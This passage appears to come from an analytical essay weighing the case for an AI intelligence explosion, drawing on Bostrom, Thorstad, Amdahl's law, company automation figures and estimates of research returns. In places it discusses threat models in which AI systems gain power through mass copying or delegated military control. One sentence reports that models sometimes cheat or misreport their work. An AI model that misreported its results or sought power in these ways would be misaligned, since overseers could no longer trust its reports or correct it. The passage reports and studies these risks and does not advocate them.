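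Benthall gives some reasons to expect recalcitrance to rise. A system would probably find the easy improvements first. Prediction, which he considers a critical part of intelligence, also has limits that a system can't overcome by rewriting itself. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get new data from the outside world. But Benthall doesn't show that AI systems are anywhere near these limits. The need for outside data is also less of an obstacle in programming, where a model can learn a lot by running its own code.

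### Bostrom's scenarios and Moore's law

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI is a copy of a human brain, its makers might quickly simplify it to run faster, or copy other people's brains as well. An AI system could also absorb more knowledge, such as the entire Library of Congress, or run on more and faster hardware. Thorstad finds these reasons fairly plausible, but objects that Bostrom doesn't show that the improvements would be large and sustained enough for an explosion. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent.

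Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight about software could produce superintelligence, or that AI systems could reach a level of general reasoning that lets them rapidly improve themselves. Thorstad replies that both suggestions restate the hope behind the hypothesis without giving evidence that either is likely.

These objections succeed. The library example has held up quite well, because training on huge quantities of text did help produce models that can program. But a company can give a model the same library only once, so the example is better evidence for a large jump than for continued acceleration.

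Bostrom appeals to history to argue that recalcitrance could fall. He supposes that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and progress in software. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so if effort is constant, recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of added capacity) must fall in inverse proportion to capacity. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since it rose eighteenfold in chip research between 1971 and 2014, and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware.

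Thorstad's point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than he thinks. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, whereas the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for one more doubling. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-millionfold over this period, and so did the number added each year. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so recalcitrance measured in transistors fell by a factor of about 165,000. If a machine's contribution to research were proportional to its transistors, Bostrom's equation would still give infinite growth in finite time, with each doubling taking about 43% less time than the last.

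But a machine's contribution to research is not proportional to its number of transistors, so Thorstad's point about intelligence is the one that matters. Computers gained millions of transistors over decades while people still did nearly all the research. Moore's law therefore can't show what happens when the technology being improved also does the research. That would require measuring how much a gain in AI's research ability speeds up the next gain, which later estimates of the returns to research effort try to do.

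Bostrom's history therefore doesn't establish that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad hasn't established that it rises in AI research either, although his examples from other fields make that a reasonable guess. Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

### Shorter bursts of improvement

Some philosophers now defend a weaker claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* grants that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. It argues that recursive self-improvement could still quickly change the capabilities of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) enough to matter for safety.

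This concedes most of what Thorstad set out to show, but even limited growth could be serious. In the case where each gain is 5% smaller than the last and growth stops at about sevenfold, AI would become about six times as capable within a year if each round took a week. A company would have little time to test one model before the next arrived, even though growth was slowing.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) concede less in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one and much easier to defend, but they also defend the strong version, using machine learning data and a mathematical model. By default, they assume in the model that the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency).

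A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that running two copies of an AI isn't like hiring two researchers, because the copies have the same ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about duplicating Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for increasingly less talented people. The commenter accepted that a few Avas would be worth a few researchers, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

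The disagreement matters for Bostrom's equation because if doubling the number of copies less than doubles the optimization power, improvement will be slower than the equation predicts. The commenter's worry is more convincing for millions of copies than for a handful, and the explosion depends on very large numbers of copies. Developers could reduce the problem by training a variety of models, though that would use some of their computing power.

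Even if the smaller claim is true, superintelligence doesn't follow, because a burst that fades at six or seven times the starting level may end well short of AI++.

### Danger without an explosion

Others answer that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Bales and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could gain power without being superintelligent. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of capable systems could cooperate. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who has developed an argument of this kind, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

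This reply drops the explosion as a premise, so it does nothing to show that superintelligence is likely. Thorstad welcomes such arguments but thinks they need more support than Bostrom's did. If AI improves slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and people have time to react, which makes it harder for one system to take control of the world. If AI has no extraordinary powers, its critics must show how it could destroy humanity or permanently ruin humanity's future, which even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not do.

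Thorstad adds that a more distant threat is less urgent, since today's safety research may not apply to future systems and later generations will be better informed. But the threat could be near even without an explosion. AI could reach human level soon and improve only gradually afterwards, and the systems safety researchers would then face might closely resemble the ones they can study now.

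## Whether writing code amounts to doing AI research

Chalmers and Bostrom began with machines of human-level intelligence, while the modern argument begins with machines that can program. Its first premise is that AI that codes well will eventually do all of AI research. AI companies now publish figures about their own work that are relevant to this premise, but they cover coding much better than the rest of research.

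### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote only a few per cent of the lines of code going into Anthropic's production software before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes, and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

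But the share of code lines Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer may spend a morning finding out why a training run keeps crashing and then fix it by changing one line, while Claude writes a thousand lines of routine tests.

The amount of code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase comes closer to measuring output. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have taken on before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were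 useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have assigned anyone to make them. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have been done otherwise.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in one of METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise means coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of these researchers, the median estimate was about four times, which the company considered somewhat too high. In August, however, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research as a whole was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

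Another Anthropic figure, which Chan and colleagues cite from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers research as well as coding. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed by itself, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%. This is the best single piece of evidence that automation is spreading beyond writing code. But Anthropic was measuring itself, and people still supervised the work. If the 26% is the easiest quarter of the work, automating the next quarter will take longer.

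OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each of them eight hours of an AI agent running, for every workday of human labour. The company sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results. Agents produced more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once.

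In an hour, an agent may write a week's worth of code or make no progress, so agent-hours are a poor measure of research labour. They are a better measure of how much work people have to supervise. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that agents' hours there outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

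### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizons show how quickly AI models are improving. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and finds the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and calls it the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only ten minutes.

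In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes. METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will reach a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 and three working months in early 2028. Chan and colleagues mention slightly more cautious, tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

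A 50% success rate is more useful when successes are easy to recognise. If a test immediately shows whether the code works, a company can run the model five times and keep an attempt that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 97% of the time. But if checking an answer takes as long as doing the task, a model that fails half the time saves very little time.

Most of METR's tasks also come with a clear goal, which real research often lacks. METR has therefore added tasks that require more judgement, and the models did much worse on these. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon is therefore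 strong evidence that AI can finish long tasks that somebody else has defined, but much weaker evidence that it can define such tasks itself.

### Amdahl's law

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits how much time it can save. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the limit. If a task took up a fraction *p* of the original time and now goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

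1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 40 go to coding. If coding becomes instantaneous, the other 60 days remain, so the project goes only 1.67 times as fast. If coding becomes eight times as fast, it takes 5 days and the project takes 65, so the project goes 1.54 times as fast. Any further improvement in coding speed could then save at most 5 more days.

| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part goes 8 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
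|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 4.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 5.9 times | 20 times |

This is why Kwa's estimate for individual researchers can be right even if Anthropic as a whole is moving less than twice as fast. By the same formula, research would go 1.35 times as fast if AI did 26% of the work without taking up anyone's time and people did the rest at their old speed. The actual gain should be larger, since AI also helps with much of the other 74%.

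Amdahl's law slightly understates the speedup here, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A team that can get any idea coded in an hour may try ten ideas instead of debating which is best, so that fast coding replaces some of the judgement. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI, where experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. But ten experiments need more chips than one, and someone has to interpret all the results.

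AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast with the same mix of tasks. Premise 1 therefore depends mostly on whether AI can learn the work that isn't coding.

### Narayanan's chain and Lambert's frictions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks people too readily assume that one kind of automation will lead to the next. In a September 2026 note, he described a series of steps from delegating tasks to an intelligence explosion, and argued that no step guarantees the next.

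Such a chain could break at several points. A company can delegate nearly all of its tasks to AI without automating anyone's job, if somebody still has to choose the tasks and check the results. It could automate the whole job of a research engineer without speeding up research much, if everyone still had to wait for experiments to finish. Even if research did speed up, it might not keep accelerating.

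The company figures mostly concern the beginning of this chain. They show that researchers delegate a great deal to AI, but they are not direct evidence that AI can do a researcher's job. According to Globaia's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that AI can't yet do major work on the central parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life". The company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but mainly because AI helps researchers rather than replacing them.

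Narayanan is right, but his point is mainly a warning against reading too much into coding figures. Automated coding could still lead to superintelligence even if no step along the way guarantees the next, so anyone who expects the process to stall has to say where. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, does so in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026).

Lambert thinks recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency over time. He accepts that models will become central to AI development, and he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he thinks friction will undermine all three assumptions. As a company puts more agents and computing power into a problem, more of the effort goes to waste or repeats earlier work. He expects progress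 to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Against premise 1, Lambert argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error at predicting text, but people don't necessarily find a model with a lower error more useful. The best researchers, in his view, make many ideas work together and keep track of many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

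Suppose ten agents each find a change that improves a small model. One change makes the model better at mathematics but worse at writing, another makes it faster but less accurate, and two of them don't work together. There are 1,024 ways to include or leave out ten changes, and no company can afford to try them all in full-sized training runs, so someone has to make a good guess about which to combine. Agents that had only learned to improve one number would have had little practice at making that guess.

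Anthropic replies that big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only every few years. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and it says Claude is already good at this. This work may also be good practice for combining changes, since many failures happen because two changes interfere with each other.

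The evidence since Lambert wrote in March is mixed. A rise from 1% to 26% in supervised work suggests that AI can automate a wider range of research than he thought. But METR found in October that the most important parts of training still depended on people, which is where he would expect automation to stall.

### Tests of judgement

AI researchers often use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose promising problems, recognise dead ends and know which results to trust. It is hard to test because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Existing tests therefore use smaller decisions, or compare a model's choices with experts' choices.

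Even in coding, a solution that passes the tests isn't always good enough to use. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report and counts the bug as fixed if the new code passes the project's tests. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's notes, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions by recent agents. The agents couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer usually would. Models have improved since then, and by May many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as their own. The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may therefore be closing, but it shows that a score can overstate an ability even when a computer can check the answers.

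Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using recordings of its researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

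This test put the researchers at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had chosen moments when they made a poor decision. In another 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong decision, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both results held in ordinary work, about two-thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be poor for a model to beat the researcher more than half the time. Models can therefore be valuable advisers, especially to someone who is stuck, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgement than the researchers. The models' improvement over five months is more impressive than either score.

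A whole piece of research involves many such decisions. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But workshops usually accept less developed work than the main conference, and reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, not whether its question was the best one to ask.

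### Can AI companies train research judgement?

AI agents have done best on research problems where success is measurable. Anthropic gave agents an open problem about how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model performs worse when it learns from the weak model's answers than when it learns from correct ones, and the aim was to close this gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the weak supervisor scored 60 points and the strong model scored 80 after learning from correct answers, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6 and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4.

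The agents did much more than write code. They came up with their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

A later study at Anthropic covered more problems. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This result makes it hard to argue that AI can only carry out other people's ideas. It also fits Lambert's view that agents do well when they have a number to improve, since all ten behaviours were measurable.

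The best argument for expecting AI to learn the rest of AI research is that AI companies can turn much of it into training exercises, as they did with coding. For example, they could ask a model to speed up a small training program and reward it according to the result. Anthropic uses such a task to test its models. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, but the comparisons between the models and with a person are still striking.

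Companies might even be able to train judgement this way. They have records of thousands of past experiments, so they could describe an experiment to a model, hide the result, and reward the model for predicting it. Chan and colleagues report that models are already better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. Companies could use a model that did this reliably to decide which experiments to skip.

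However, some decisions take too long to check. A company can't quickly find out whether a new research direction was a good one, and it may need an expensive training run to learn whether an idea works in a very large model. Past experiments also provide little evidence about ideas that nobody thought of trying. Salvaggio's doubt that skill at checkable tasks carries over applies more to this part of AI research than to the rest.

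Training may also carry over poorly even between tasks that computers can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures of AI progress and found acceleration in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, also involves writing code, but allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress there may not have accelerated because recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, though it had too little data to be sure. If this explanation is right, companies may have to train each research skill separately instead of relying on coding training to improve most of them.

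The tests of judgement fit this account fairly well. Models improved quickly at choosing the next step in a session, where feedback comes within hours, but did badly at designing evaluations for METR, where it may take months to learn whether a design was good. Two tests are not enough to establish a pattern, but a company that wants to automate its research now has good reason to collect the missing training data.

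### How much of the premise is secure

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, and it can also carry out well-defined research tasks. OpenAI believes it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do such tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Models also sometimes cheat or misreport what they have done. A misreported experiment can waste weeks of later work, so people will have to keep checking many results even after AI can produce them.

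AI will probably soon be able to run whole projects once people have chosen the question and a way to measure success, though this is less certain. Agents have already done this for several safety problems, and time horizons are growing quickly. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, roughly when METR's trend would reach three-month projects if it continues.

No one has yet shown that AI research can be fully automated. AI would have to choose good problems, combine many changes into one model, and recognise which findings matter. Models are still clearly weak at choosing problems, and there is little direct evidence about the other two abilities, but there is no strong reason to think AI can't learn all three. Anthropic notes that models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny and then became good at it, and thinks research taste may improve in the same way. However,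 people have written at length about why jokes are funny, whereas much of what good researchers know about choosing problems has never been written down.

The argument could hold for some time without this last part. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the total work. If it were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would allow research to go up to 20 times as fast, with people still setting the directions. That assumes each project needs no more direction than before. If good directions became harder to find, and each project took people twice as long to direct, the limit would fall to 10 times.

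## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Doublings of intelligence can come faster and faster even if each is harder to bring about than the last, because the research labour can grow too. This happens if, for example, every doubling makes the next one 50% harder but also doubles the research labour. Thorstad argued on his blog that harder doublings must come more and more slowly, even when self-improving AI does all the research, but his concession to Sevilla suggests he accepts that they need not. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether the difficulty of the research rises faster than the labour available to do it.

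Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and if it takes one and a half times as many.

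| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed, if the number triples | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Papers needed, if the number rises by half | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases, but in one, progress gradually dies out, and in the other it speeds up so much that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. The break-even point between the two is a doubling in the number of papers.

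AI labour could grow quickly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the number of AI researchers a company could afford would grow a hundredfold in eight months to two years. Some of the fall in price came from better chips, so software improvements alone would take longer. Even so, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

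### What Bloom and his co-authors found

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the rate of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it and found the pattern Thorstad relies on, including the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014.

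The toy example shows that a feedback loop depends on how much harder research becomes *with each doubling of the technology*. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Bloom and his co-authors, instead measures how much harder research became over time, though sceptics often cite it as if it settled the matter. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21 times over the period, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore needed just 14% more effort than the one before, much less than the 100% at which the loop would break even. There was no explosion in chip progress because people were still doing the research.

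### The growth equation

To make this precise, Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is research labour, and *dA/dt* is how fast quality is rising. The number *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The number *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

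Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves per unit of time:

growth rate = *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If labour stays the same and *β* is 1, the growth rate halves every time quality doubles. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the last, as in Thorstad's blog post.

After full automation, AI supplies the labour. Chan and colleagues assume that *E* is then proportional to *A*, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. This is easy to justify if better software simply means cheaper software, since halving the computation each AI researcher uses lets a company run twice as many. Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives

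growth rate = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Whether growth speeds up depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, known as the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, it falls.

Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The two definitions agree if *λ* is 1. In the toy example, *r* is about 0.6 when the number of papers triples and about 1.7 when it rises by half.

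The equation makes an old idea testable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had already identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind can improve by using its intelligence to improve itself.

### Two cases

Chan and colleagues take *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, so *r* is about 1.4 and *λ* − *β* is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

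Quality has to double about 8.5 times for progress to become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency (how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability). The next takes 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and nine doublings take about 17 months in total. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

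If nothing else intervened, the software would become infinitely good less than two months later. Chan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the equation breaks down, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips can only run so fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also argues that growth to infinity is harder than models of this kind suggest, because each cycle of improvement takes time.

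Eth and Davidson illustrate the case of *r* below 1 with a value of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes only a month, because automated researchers have just arrived in huge numbers. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which they think is perhaps comparable to a year of progress today, including the gains from new chips. In the next ten months it would improve only about fourfold. A company whose AI could already do all of its research might therefore see a very dramatic year even if premise 2 were false.

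*r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. The first three rows of the table below have the same *r*, and in each of them the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 91% | 44 months |
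| 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 135% | Never |

The value of 1.40 for *λ* is doubtful. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues themselves say that extra researchers duplicate effort, which should put *λ* below 1. They also expect full automation to replace a company's thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions. If *λ* were 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which is absurd. The 17-month calculation avoids this problem by starting from today's pace, as if the extra millions made no immediate difference. It therefore uses a conservative estimate of the initial pace, but probably overstates how quickly the pace would rise afterwards.

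### How researchers estimate *r*

Nobody can observe a fully automated research operation yet, but *r* should also apply to human researchers, so economists can estimate it from past data. If software improved at a roughly steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of the research, and *r* is the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of research effort.

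Eth and Davidson estimate *r* for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of 4. They warn readers to be especially cautious about this figure. The warning is justified, because close to half of the algorithm families behind it barely improved.

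They put more weight on estimates by Epoch AI, which compared efficiency with the number of researchers in particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these to current AI, but its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards because these studies mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which multiply the gains from better training methods and might as much as double *r*. The studies also miss software advances that let models do entirely new things, which might double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing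 power was growing fast, so Eth and Davidson cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

That last adjustment matters most. Before it, the report's range for *r* was 1 to 4, which would make an explosion the expected result of full automation. The adjusted range of 0.5 to 2 is centred, in proportional terms, on the break-even point of 1.

The estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill. Their central values for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability, run from 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so the data can't rule out a fizzle in those fields.

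The intervals also cover only the uncertainty within the model, and would be wider if they included doubts about whether the data measure the right things. Ho and Whitfill, who have such doubts themselves, think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and would rather run experiments than refine the historical estimates.

### Authors, chips and training runs

Research labour is hard to count. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people who have published papers in a field. This leaves out engineers who never publish, and researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas prove useful. Leaving them out doesn't matter if their numbers grew at the same rate as the number of people counted, but nobody knows whether they did.

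An invented example shows how much this could change the answer. If software efficiency doubled seven times while the number of authors doubled five times, *r* would be 1.4. If true research labour doubled eight times, because companies hired engineers faster than universities produced authors, *r* would be about 0.9. If it doubled only four times, *r* would be 1.75.

The growth of computing power is a more serious problem, because it consistently pushes the estimates upward. Researchers had more and more chips to test ideas on, and some algorithms, including the transformer, bring large gains only at large scale. A calculation that includes only labour counts progress that came from the extra chips as progress that came from researchers. If extra computing power produced three of the seven doublings in the example, labour accounts for the other four, and *r* falls from 1.4 to 0.8. Chan and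 colleagues agree that this makes existing estimates of *r* too high for a world in which the stock of chips is fixed.

The chip industry's figures have a similar weakness. In earlier work, Davidson estimated an *r* of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. But like Bloom and his co-authors, he measured effort in money, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people. The value for labour alone would be lower. It would have to be much lower to fall below 1, though, so the history of chips is still good evidence that a field can have steeply rising costs and an *r* above 1 at the same time.

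A third difficulty is that the existing estimates for AI measure training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation it takes to run a model. If a company finds a way to train the same model with half the computation, it doesn't get any extra researchers. It could use the saving to train a larger and more capable model, but that model might need more computation to run, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would be worth. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

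*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to deal with this by calculating separate returns for making AI cheaper to run and for making it more capable. In this model, both returns have to be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion. If the return on efficiency were 1.4 and the return on capability 0.9, a company could run more and more copies of its AI researchers, but they wouldn't get better fast enough for growth to keep accelerating. This is a stricter test than Chan and colleagues' equation, which only requires *r* to be above 1 for a single measure of quality.

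Differences in capability could also mean that the true *r* is higher than the estimates. A thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has in an afternoon. If so, a more capable model adds more research labour than its training efficiency suggests. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons why the estimates might be too low, along with the omission of improvements made after initial training. There is currently no good way to tell whether these omissions outweigh the effect of the growing supply of chips.

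Even if *r* is above 1 now, it can't stay there for ever, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Training such a system will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for more efficient learning. They also point out that the earlier full automation arrives, the less likely *r* is to have already dropped below 1.

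### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who predicted the boom in cheap solar power, is usually optimistic about technology. But Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has, but sees no evidence for a sudden explosion anytime soon. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he may be doing the same, and that everyone needs better data.

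The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, summarises its reasoning in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argues from OpenAI's data that AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process. He also argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the previous one, and faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. He saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

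In the growth equation, a gap of 5 to 10 times and an *r* of 1.4 can both hold, because the 1.4 applies once AI does all the research, so that doubling software quality doubles research labour. Before then, people still do part of the work, so doubling software quality raises total research labour by less. At that *r*, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of quality raises research labour by at least 64%. If it raised labour by only 5 to 10%, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak.

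Figures that low are quite possible while people still do a large part of the work. If AI has made four-fifths of a research project eight times as fast, the whole project goes 3.3 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If AI then doubles its speed on the same tasks, the project goes 4 times as fast as it did without AI, a further gain of only 20%. The loop gets much stronger if better AI also takes over some of the remaining fifth, and at full automation no human work remains to slow it.

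### Why Naam and Forethought reach opposite answers

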